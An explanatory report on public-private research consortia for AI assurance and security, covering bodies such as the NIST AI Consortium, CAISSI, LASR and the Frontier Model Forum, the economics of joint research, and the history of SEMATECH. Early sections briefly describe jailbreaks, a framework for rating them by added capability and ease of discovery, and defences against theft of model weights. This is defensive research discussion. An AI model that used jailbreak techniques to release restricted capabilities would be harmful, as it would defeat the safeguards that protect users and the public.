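# Public-private research consortia for AI assurance and security: how they are built and how they choose what to study

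## What these consortia are and who takes part

A public-private research consortium for AI assurance and security is a group of governments, companies and universities that jointly study how to test and protect AI systems. Members contribute some mix of money, staff, computing power, data and access to AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, runs one with more than 280 member organisations, and the British government funds a smaller one that works only on security. Industry groups, grant funds and government testing centres do related work, often with the same companies. Nearly all of these bodies were set up in 2023 or later, and several have already changed their names.

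### Assurance, security and what rivals will share

AI assurance means producing evidence, by testing, measurement or audit, that an AI system does what its maker claims and fails within known limits. A basic research question is whether a test predicts failures in use. Suppose a developer scores five models on the same test before release, then counts how often each one fails for customers. A buyer can learn something from the score if the models that scored best also fail least, but the score is weak evidence if the two rankings are barely related, however carefully the developer ran the test. An outside researcher can often run the test alone, but counting the failures requires usage records, which the companies hold.

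AI security means protecting AI models, their data and the machines they run on from theft, tampering and manipulation. A typical question is how to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are files, so a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a proposal for a US consortium, lists several defences: confidential computing (hardware that shields data even while a chip is processing it), strict access controls, specialised hardware protections and constant monitoring. Engineers must work with the weights every day, so much of the research concerns how tightly a company can secure the weights before training and service suffer.

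AI assurance and security overlap in the study of jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to release capabilities or information its safeguards should restrict. Researchers study jailbreaks to block them, which is security work, and to measure how well the safeguards hold, which is assurance.

Research on jailbreaks is also a good example of pre-competitive research, which rivals are willing to share because the results do not by themselves decide who wins customers. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that the large AI developers support, has published a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that an assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. Amazon, Anthropic,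 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the scale. None of them gains customers from the scale itself, though a company whose safeguards do well on it might. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### How a consortium differs from its neighbours

A research consortium is a group of independent organisations that commit resources to a shared research programme under one agreement. The NIST AI Consortium closely fits this description. Its members sign a research agreement with NIST, which expects them to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, or space for workshops. Six task groups carry out the work. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, one looks for gaps in the science of AI evaluation, another writes templates for documenting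 datasets and models, and a third shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

A standards body differs in producing specifications for others to follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they are modelling it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. They intend to start it without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea has political support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* describes an accord between the White House and six companies that encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards.

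Members of an information-sharing group share what they already know. Frontier Model Forum firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum wants to try the arrangement with AI companies outside its membership.

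In a grant programme, funders pay others to do research and need not do any themselves. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from four AI developers and several philanthropists, works this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) records a first round of $4 million for 12 recipients and a second of more than $5.2 million for 11, an average of roughly $400,000 per recipient across both rounds. The fund chose the second-round recipients from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

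A government testing centre examines particular systems. The American one is CAISSI, part of NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 CAISSI also assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

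Most real bodies do more than one of these jobs. The NIST AI Consortium does research, but one of its task groups also writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that NIST feeds into the private sector's standards process. The Frontier Model Forum develops best practices, runs the information exchange and has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has no government members, so it is an industry body rather than a public-private one. Besides its testing, CAISI has signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, according to NIST. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tests models and runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project.

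The planned standards authority may add to the overlap. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, its organisers wanted it to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. They had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISSI.

This mixture of jobs is a practical problem for a founder because the jobs require different relationships with the companies. A testing centre needs some distance from the firms it examines, while an information-sharing group needs those firms to trust it with details of their weaknesses.

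### What each side brings and wants

Companies hold the most capable models, the computing power to run experiments on them and the engineers who know how they behave once deployed. Kraprayoon suggests that companies might be persuaded to share through an exchange in which they contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, a company would get government-funded researchers working on its own deployment problems, early access to results, shared rights to inventions and a partner to split the costs. Kraprayoon argues that companies will accept because they cannot sell to regulated industries and large enterprises without better security. This argument is plausible for problems customers can see, but weaker for research with no foreseeable commercial return, which Kraprayoon expects the market to neglect.

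Companies also have less technical motives for joining. When Nvidia and nearly 40 other firms were launching the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, the security consultant John Strand said that many such initiatives try to establish industry standards before governments legislate (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). Muncaster also reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had not signed up, for reasons that were unclear. Membership can have advertising value too, and NIST requires its members to describe their participation in fixed wording, which includes a statement that the agency endorses no product.

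Universities bring researchers who do not work for the companies whose systems they study. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research provide some of the same independence. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the US consortium at its launch as a way to advance evaluation science, in a statement that NIST published. The American and British government centres have also tested models before release, though by agreement with the developer. Given that testing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far in arguing that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

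In exchange, academics want funding, access to models they could not otherwise study, and the freedom to publish, on which their careers depend. Safety concerns can delay or restrict publication. With money from the AI Safety Fund, the firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, the dataset and the research papers were still awaiting a review of whether releasing them would itself be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed three tiers for biological test results: public, open to trusted experts only, and private. A doctoral student whose main finding had to stay private would have little work to submit for examination.

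Governments contribute money, legal powers and classified knowledge of threats. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) started with more than £8 million of public funds (Horton, 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*). The University of Oxford, one of the partners, calls the model catalytic, meaning that the initial public investment should attract industry. Intelligence agencies know which attackers are active and what they want, which companies can rarely learn on their own. CAISSI coordinates its evaluation methods with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence community.

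In return, governments want to know early what new models can do. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US centre assess early versions before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Governments also want tools for their own use. One NIST task group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. A third aim is national advantage, which may matter to foreign universities and companies considering membership. CAISSI's duties include securing US dominance of international standards, and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists commercial advantage alongside national security in its statement of purpose.

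### The main bodies in late 2026

| Body | Sponsor | Members | Founded | Main activity and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium (AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026) | US Commerce Department, through NIST | More than 280 organisations | 2023 | Measurement research and draft standards; open to new members |
| CAISSI (earlier the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI) | US Commerce Department, through NIST | None; voluntary agreements with developers | 2023 | Testing models; active |
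| LASR | UK government | Government bodies, Plexal, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute | 2024 | AI security research and its commercial use; active |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with companies and other governments | None; 60 funded projects | 2025 | Research grants; first awards in March 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on its board in 2025 | 2023 | Best practices, information-sharing, AI Safety Fund; active |
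| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia and other companies | Nearly 40 companies | 2026 | Open-source security tools; newly launched |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Planned | Safety standards and accreditation of auditors |

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explains, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The new term covers ordinary commercial AI and does not imply a system beyond human ability. CAISI became CAISSI as a result, but the consortium kept its name. On its page for applicants, updated on 20 October, NIST still invites them to join the "NIST AI Consortium" while asking for expertise in "super intelligence metrology". NIST had expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026, after the May reorganisation.

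Membership differs between consortia. NIST's published list of the consortium's members includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Boeing, the Baylor College of Medicine, the Bank Policy Institute and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. MeriTalk reports that state and local governments also take part. LASR has a handful of core partners with assigned roles. Oxford supplies doctoral researchers and studies supply chains, Queen's University Belfast develops security technology with companies, the Turing Institute does research for national security, and Plexal, an innovation company, deals with industry. In 2026 LASR also ran an open call on AI supply chains, which lets it reach beyond these partners.

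Disclosed budgets are modest. The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. The Alignment Project is larger, with £27 million awarded to 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

### The decisions a founder faces

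Someone setting up a new body of this kind has to settle roughly the following, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. Whether to share the research at all, given that companies might do some of it anyway and some results may be too dangerous to circulate. SEMATECH, the US chipmakers' consortium of the 1980s and after, and the cybersecurity partnerships offer the longest experience to learn from.
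2. Which legal form to use, whom to admit and on what terms.
3. How rivals can cooperate without breaking competition law.
4. Which questions to study first, and who chooses them.
5. How to divide money, computing power and access to models among members of very unequal means.
6. How to protect the agenda from a dominant funder, a change of government or the demands of secrecy.
7. What to measure, so that the founder can later tell whether the consortium produced research that would not have happened without it.

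## Deciding whether research should be shared at all

AI companies already do assurance and security research on their own, so a founder has to decide which research a consortium would improve. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with models in which rival firms choose their research budgets and then compete for customers. The models are crude, but a founder can draw a usable test from them. The first step is to ask whether a company gains or loses when a rival makes progress on the problem.

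### Two reasons to cooperate

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) distinguishes two motives for joint research, one of which is to coordinate spending. Some of the benefit of a company's research reaches competitors, who read its papers, hire its staff and copy what works. A company setting its research budget alone ignores this benefit, which economists call a spillover, but companies that set their budgets together can take it into account.

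The other motive is to share results, so that companies don't each pay for the same work. Suppose ten AI developers each spend $1 million building the same test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. If they build it once and share it, the industry spends $9 million less and every developer still has the test. So a fall in research spending doesn't prove that a consortium has failed, as Flamm and Wang argue in response to an earlier statistical study of SEMATECH.

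Sharing can also raise research spending, because cheaper groundwork makes more projects worthwhile. Two companies might each need $6 million of preliminary research before spending $4 million on a product of their own, which would earn $9 million. Alone, each would lose $1 million, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $7 million and earns $9 million, and total research spending rises from zero to $14 million.

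### When joint budgets raise research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when coordination increases research and when it reduces it. Their model has two identical firms that choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. If a firm does x units of research, its own unit cost falls by x and its rival's falls by βx. The spillover share β is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if everything does. Research gets steadily more expensive, with x units costing γx²/2.

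Write M for the market size less the initial unit cost, and s for the slope of demand. A firm that sets its research budget alone does

x = M(2 − β) / [4.5sγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

and if the two firms set their budgets jointly, but still compete for customers, each does

x = M(1 + β) / [4.5sγ − (1 + β)²].

With M = 10, s = 1 and γ = 4, the term 4.5sγ equals 18. At β = 0.8, setting budgets jointly rather than separately raises research per firm from 12/15.84 = 0.76 to 18/14.76 = 1.22. At β = 0.2, it lowers research per firm from 18/15.84 = 1.14 to 12/16.56 = 0.72.

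| | β = 0.8, separate | β = 0.8, joint | β = 0.2, separate | β = 0.2, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Total output | 7.58 | 8.13 | 7.58 | 7.25 |
| Profit per firm | 13.20 | 13.55 | 11.77 | 12.08 |
| Research per firm that is best for society | 3.78 | 3.78 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The reversal comes from two opposite effects of a rival's research on a firm. It lowers the firm's costs, because some of the research leaks, but it also lowers the rival's costs, which lets the rival take some of the firm's sales. In this model a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect is proportional to 2β − 1. If β exceeds one half, each firm's research helps the other on balance, and firms that decide together do more of it. If β is below one half, each firm's research hurts the other on balance, and firms that decide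 together do less.

A founder can rarely measure β, but can ask companies whether they would be better or worse off if a competitor solved the problem. In the model, the answer determines whether joint budgets raise research. Companies' enthusiasm for joining is not a reliable sign that they do, because joint budgets raise profits even in the case where research falls by more than a third and customers get less.

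Even when cooperation helps, it closes only a small part of the gap between how much research firms do and the level that is best for society. At β = 0.8 that level is 3.78, about three times what the cooperating firms do, so there would still be a case for public money even if a consortium succeeded.

In an erratum to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) discuss what determines the spillover rate β. Generic, pre-competitive research usually leaks more than applied development, and firms can use a rival's results more easily when their products are standardised. Members can also raise β to 1 among themselves by contracting to work in one laboratory and communicate fully.

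### Free riding and the price of membership

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, studied ventures whose members share all their results. Such a venture produces less technological improvement than companies working separately if each member decides for itself how much to contribute. If the members set their contributions jointly, producers and consumers together benefit most from the venture when firms compete on quantity, and usually when they compete on price. Flamm and Wang rank arrangements by what they call effective research, which is a company's own research plus what it can use of everyone else's. A joint venture with committed funding produces the most effective research, and one with voluntary funding produces the least.

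In the two-firm example with β = 1, firms that commit do 1.43 units of research each, while firms that contribute voluntarily do 0.63. Effective research is 2.86 with commitment and 1.25 without it, compared with 1.36 for separate firms at either of the earlier spillover levels. Which arrangement ranks last depends on the model. In this example, effective research is only 0.87 when β = 0.2 and firms set budgets jointly without sharing anything extra.

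Voluntary funding does badly because of free riding. A member that funds an extra unit of research pays its full cost and gives its rival the same benefit it gets itself. It also receives the rival's results whether or not it contributes. A founder who persuades companies to share everything but leaves contributions optional could therefore end up with less research than before. The NIST AI Consortium accepts contributions ranging from models to workshop space, which looks closer to voluntary than to committed funding.

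Companies can also free ride on their industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a serious accident at one AI developer would damage them all, so each is tempted to spend less on safety and rely on the others' caution. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours an insurance mandate, but the incentive exists whether or not a mandate is the right remedy.

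Flamm and Wang also show when joining is worthwhile. If N members split the cost equally, each pays 1/N of every shared dollar, so a member gains only if a dollar of shared research is worth more to it than 1/N of a dollar spent on its own research. In a consortium of ten, a shared dollar must be worth more than 10 cents of the member's own research spending. Government money makes the condition easier to meet, because a private dollar matched by a public one buys two dollars of shared research.

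The condition is too weak for research that the consortium will publish, because a company can read the results without joining. Suppose a shared dollar is worth 30 cents to a member of the ten-company consortium and 25 cents to an outsider. Joining costs the company 10 cents and adds only 5 cents of benefit, so it should stay out even though it meets the condition. A consortium that publishes its findings needs to offer members something else, such as earlier access or a say in what it studies.

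### Four AI problems

Some defences help sell a product. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that affect their revenue, such as chatbots that give bad customer service. A developer whose assistant resists manipulation better than its competitors' can win business customers, and it can keep much of the method inside its own systems. Because one developer's progress hurts its rivals, developers that set their budgets jointly would probably do less of this research. A consortium should mostly leave it to individual companies.

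Evaluation science is much better suited to shared research. Once a researcher has shown how to tell whether a test predicts failures in use, every developer can apply the method. The results also become more valuable when rivals use it, because buyers can compare products on the same test. Most companies would be glad if a competitor solved this problem, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Consortium members would therefore need to commit staff and usage records in advance.

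General tools for protecting model weights, such as hardware that shields data during processing, would help every developer. Each developer may also want its rivals protected if stolen weights could cause an accident that damages the whole industry. But a company's own network layout and access rules have little value to others and would help an attacker. Kraprayoon expects defences against nation states to take years of research, which companies may fail to coordinate without a clear signal of demand. This supports sharing the general tools, though a government could also signal demand by promising to buy them.

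The strongest case for joint research is probably failures that arise when many AI agents (systems that act with some independence) interact. Agents from different developers may behave acceptably on their own but cause problems together, and no single developer can reproduce those problems without the others' systems. It may also be unclear who is liable, so no company has much reason to pay for a solution. The companies would need to give researchers access to their agents, but governments would probably have to provide much of the funding.

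### Where the models fit badly

The theory mostly assumes that every firm in an industry joins. In real consortia, only some firms join, and members continue their private research alongside the shared programme. SEMATECH's members funded common projects while competing on internal ones, and the consortium received a government subsidy for its first eight years, which the standard models leave out. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* includes parallel private research in its model and reaches a more encouraging result. In that model, shared and private research reinforce each other, and shared research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are higher.

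The firms in the two-firm example are also identical, so neither gives up a lead by sharing, but a leading AI developer might reasonably expect to teach its rivals more than it learns. In the models, firms that cooperate on research still compete for customers, but Sovinsky's evidence on US joint ventures is consistent with some of them having helped firms collude instead.

A more serious problem with applying these economic models to AI is that they assume research lowers production costs, whereas much assurance research lowers the chance of harm, often to people who are neither members nor customers. Companies that maximise their joint profits have no reason to count that harm, so they may underfund the research however well they cooperate.

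Labs may also use better safety research to go faster. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a reason to expect less from such research. Gan models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds and ignores losses outside the industry.

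In Gan's baseline scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and the labs kept the same pace, the probability would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a consortium could succeed at its research while society received only part of the benefit.

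### The case against sharing

Shared programmes tend to narrow the range of ideas researchers pursue. In *Collaborative R&D*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist David Mowery warned that a common industry vision risks "collective myopia", especially when a technology is young and nobody knows which approach will work. AI assurance is in that position. Trout dates the study of dangerous capabilities in AI systems to 2024, and serious work on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, to about 2020. A consortium that chose one method for the whole industry now could easily choose the wrong one.

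Joint research can also widen the range of approaches that firms try. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, model two firms that choose among many possible approaches, only one of which will succeed. Working separately, the firms duplicate some of each other's work. A joint venture can avoid this duplication. When competition is weak or outside finance is expensive, it spends the savings on approaches that neither firm would have tried. When competition is stronger and money is easy to raise, it keeps the savings and tries fewer approaches than the separate firms would have.

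Brunner and colleagues note that the limited budget could equally be researchers' time. In AI assurance, time is probably scarcer than cash, at least at the large developers, which makes a venture that removes duplication more attractive. A founder can also preserve some diversity by setting up rival teams. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting an industry-wide venture into competing ones lowers prices in some circumstances, and that two ventures were best in those circumstances.

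Another objection is that reaching agreement takes time. Mowery examined a small sample of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts under which US federal laboratories do research with outside parties. Negotiations over intellectual property often delayed the work, although most of the companies had little interest in patenting the results. An AI consortium that spent a year negotiating intellectual property terms might start by studying models its members had already replaced.

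Companies also have to do research of their own to develop what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to use other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms invest in research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories, so spillovers may encourage research spending rather than discourage it, as the usual theory predicts. For a consortium, however, the need to absorb results reduces the savings from sharing. Mowery found that the companies that benefited most from CRADAs had invested heavily in staff exchanges, travel and communication, which small firms often could not afford to do.

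Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, show that the difficulty of absorbing a rival's research weakens the case for joint ventures even when members share all their information. In one version of their model, this difficulty runs from 0 to 1. For two identical firms at a difficulty of 0.2, a nominal spillover of 0.8 has the effect of a spillover of about 0.45. That is below the threshold of one-half in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, so joint budgets would reduce research even though the nominal spillover made it seem well suited to cooperation. An evaluation method that only its inventors can run may therefore be a poor candidate for a consortium, even if they publish it freely.

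Theory also suggests that consortia should favour fundamental research, because it has the largest spillovers. Mowery observed that most industry-led consortia chose work with a three-to-five-year horizon, and thought that university-industry partnerships might support longer projects better.

### Grants, prizes, procurement and regulation

A government that wants more assurance research can fund it without forming a consortium, most simply through grants. The funder can back competing approaches without needing rival companies to agree. In Leahy and Neary's model, policies that increase knowledge outside the industry have a further strategic benefit, which favours university research. Grants can also be quick. Kraprayoon points to an earlier US programme of small, fast grants in which more than 10% of projects were tied to transformative results. However, money alone does not give academics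 access to a company's unreleased model or its usage records, and such access is the main advantage of having companies as members.

Prizes suit problems where a sponsor can recognise success but does not know who will achieve it. For example, a government could reward the first team to extract protected weights from a test machine. A prize for "understanding" a model would be hard to award, because researchers disagree about what would count. Entrants also have to finance their own attempts, which favours organisations that already have money and computing power.

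Procurement works best once engineers can write a specification. Under an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it to an agreed standard. Kraprayoon suggests using one to secure the large computing clusters that train AI models. Suppliers would have a customer and could compete on how to meet the standard, so this may work better than a consortium for the later stages of protecting model weights. It would do little for evaluation science, where researchers must first work out what a good test is.

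Regulation reaches companies that would never join a consortium, and it can make them account for harm to outsiders. Its effect depends on what the rules cover. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, although the labs again offset part of the gain by speeding up. A common limit on development speed lowers the probability to about 6%. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and does not limit development speed. Regulators need reliable tests to enforce most safety rules, so regulation often depends on the research that a consortium or a grant programme would produce.

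Trout proposes that the law require AI developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. If they had to do this through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, they would in effect be forced to collaborate on safety research, and none could free ride by staying out. The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners created an institute that inspects plants and conducts research, and their mutual insurer covers only the institute's members. Trout credits the threat of government action with keeping the system effective. A mutual for AI developers would still have little reason to fund speculative work unrelated to their current products, so the most exploratory research would be left to public grants.

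Public money can also fund a consortium, but how the cost is split with industry affects what research gets done. Mowery argued that if companies pay very little, the work may be of no use to them, and if they must pay more than about 75%, they may stay away or propose projects they would have done anyway. He found no correct figure in between, either in theory or from experience. Companies expect little return from research on interacting agents, so a founder would probably need to set industry's share of that work well below 75% and ask for access to models instead.

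## How the semiconductor consortia were built and why their agendas changed

The US chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH changed its research agenda within two years of its founding. Its members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they ended up mainly helping their equipment suppliers. Because the federal government paid half the costs, its auditors followed the change closely, so the reasons for it are unusually well documented.

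### The Japanese model and the American copy

In the mid-1970s the Japanese government feared that the country's computer makers would not survive once it opened the market to foreign competitors. It set up the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project, in which companies improved their methods of making chips for mainframe computers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) puts the project's budget at about $70 million a year from 1976 to 1979, of which the government paid 40%. Public funding stopped in 1980, and the project continued until 1986 on about $40 million a year. NTT, then the state telephone company, sponsored parallel projects.

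By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Observers in both countries gave the VLSI projects much of the credit, though Flamm and Wang also cite a revisionist account. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of US chipmakers might endanger national security.

Fourteen US companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988. Together they had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity. The budget was about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Congress wanted industry to be in charge. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the law limited the department's power to change the research programme. DARPA, the department's research agency, monitored the work and took part in board meetings without being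 a member.

SEMATECH admitted only US companies. In 1988 it turned away Japan's NEC, although NEC made chips in the United States. American makers of equipment and materials took part through their own association, SEMI/SEMATECH, which held one board seat on behalf of about 140 firms.

Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, and none could give notice until December 1989, according to *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990), a report to Congress for the federal council that reviewed the consortium. Every founder was therefore committed until the end of 1991. This made SEMATECH more like a joint venture with committed funding than a voluntary one. Members also lent engineers to SEMATECH, typically for two years. These engineers made up nearly 60% of the technical staff in 1991 and took what they had learned back to their employers.

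### What the dues rule did

Under the terms members originally approved, each paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the private share of the budget ($15 million when that share was $100 million). The table applies the rule to three firms of different sizes.

| Chip revenue | 1% of revenue | Dues | Dues as a share of revenue | Dues as a share of the private budget |
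|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $0.6 million | $1 million | 1.7% | 1% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% | 5% |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5% | 15% |

As a share of sales, the smallest firm pays more than three times as much as the largest. Chipmakers generally spent about 10% of their sales on research, according to figures in GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). At that rate, the smallest firm would pay a sixth of its research budget to the consortium, and the largest a twentieth.

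The small firm still gets more research for its money. It pays $1 million for access to a $200 million programme, or half a cent for each dollar of shared research, while the largest firm pays 7.5 cents. But when GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH, most said they had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. Their companies had benefited slightly at most from SEMATECH's research.

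Companies that joined SEMATECH late also owed dues for every year since its founding. A small firm joining in the fifth year would have had to pay at least $5 million at once. SEMATECH introduced this rule to stop companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded. By 1992 its board had agreed in principle to drop the rule, but it had no serious applicant to offer the new terms to.

Each member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid, and SEMATECH told GAO that its dues structure kept large members from dominating. Large members could still exert pressure by threatening to leave. If a company paying $15 million left, the consortium would lose that money and could lose an equal amount in federal matching funds, together 15% of its budget. Losing a company that paid the minimum could reduce the budget by only 1%. SEMATECH's officials seem to have cared most about the largest members, since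 they suggested that federal support continue until one of those members withdrew because it no longer benefited enough.

The cap also gave large members a reason to resist a bigger programme. If the private share had risen to $120 million, the maximum dues would have risen to $18 million, but the formula would have left everyone else's dues unchanged.

### From shared processes to common suppliers

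Executives from member companies and suppliers wrote SEMATECH's first research plan in 1987. The consortium would operate much like a chipmaker but would not sell its chips. It would run three demonstration production lines in Austin, Texas, making chips with features of 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.35 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Members would then use the finished processes in their own factories. SEMATECH would spend more than 80% of its budget in-house.

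DARPA had doubts about the plan from the start. Before it released money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan and devote at least 20% of its spending to outside research. The members' reluctance to share their manufacturing processes was a bigger obstacle. A chipmaker's process helps determine its costs and therefore how well it competes with the other members. Ham and colleagues identify this reluctance as the main reason the agenda changed.

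Even willing members would have had trouble using the results. Their factories varied so widely in quality that many could not have adopted a highly sophisticated process, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). The plan was also too ambitious for its budget. By the end of 1988, SEMATECH had scrapped its plans for a second factory, cut its hiring targets, and doubled the share of its 1989 commitments planned for outside research, to 40%.

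Early in 1989 an internal study gave the consortium a more urgent problem. Members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from US suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. Mayer reports that US equipment makers' share of the world market had fallen from 66% in 1984 to 49.5% in 1988. Most of these companies were small, with 88% of US equipment and materials firms selling $25 million or less a year. Chipmakers also complained that several Japanese suppliers had delayed delivering their newest machines to American customers by two years or more. The chipmakers hesitated to show their designs to suppliers with ties to Japanese chipmakers.

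All the members could therefore gain from stronger American suppliers, and none was rich enough to rescue them alone. In June 1989 SEMATECH added the word "domestic" to its mission statement and reorganised itself to manage outside contracts. Its first priority was equipment for which members might otherwise depend dangerously on foreign suppliers, its second was technologies that would give members a significant advantage if they arrived early, and its third was risky projects that no single firm might attempt. Outside research accounted for 20% of spending in 1988, 30% in 1989 and 53% of the 1990 budget. SEMATECH reduced its work on manufacturing methods and dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips.

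A project with GCA illustrates the new approach. GCA supplied steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. SEMATECH bought 14 of them and placed them in four members' factories, where engineers tested them in ordinary production and sent back data for the design of GCA's next model. Members could then buy the machines at their depreciated value. IBM bought all four of its steppers, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two. GCA got revenue, detailed criticism and renewed contact with customers it had almost lost.

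Disputes with suppliers over intellectual property held up SEMATECH's contracts, and only three were in place by the end of June 1989. Suppliers also worried that their designs would leak to competitors at the shared site in Austin. In response, SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' premises and generally let them own the resulting inventions. It signed 14 more contracts in the second half of the year.

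Members then had to decide who could buy the improved machines. At first they gave themselves exclusive rights for a year, but suppliers could not compete worldwide while turning away most of their customers. From 1991 members had only the right to order and receive new equipment first. This helped the suppliers but reduced the advantage of membership, since Japanese chipmakers could buy the same machines soon afterwards. Individual members could still buy Japanese equipment while others supported the American firms. GAO's *Federal Research* suggested in 1990 that Congress make further funding depend on members' commitment to their suppliers.

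Some of the most popular results were ways of measuring and specifying equipment. SEMATECH produced a standard model for calculating the cost of owning a machine from its purchase price, running costs and the share of wafers it spoils. At least 8 of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had adopted it, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software. Common specifications also saved suppliers work. One company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because customers had asked for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked them and made the first ten the standard version, which cut development time by nine months.

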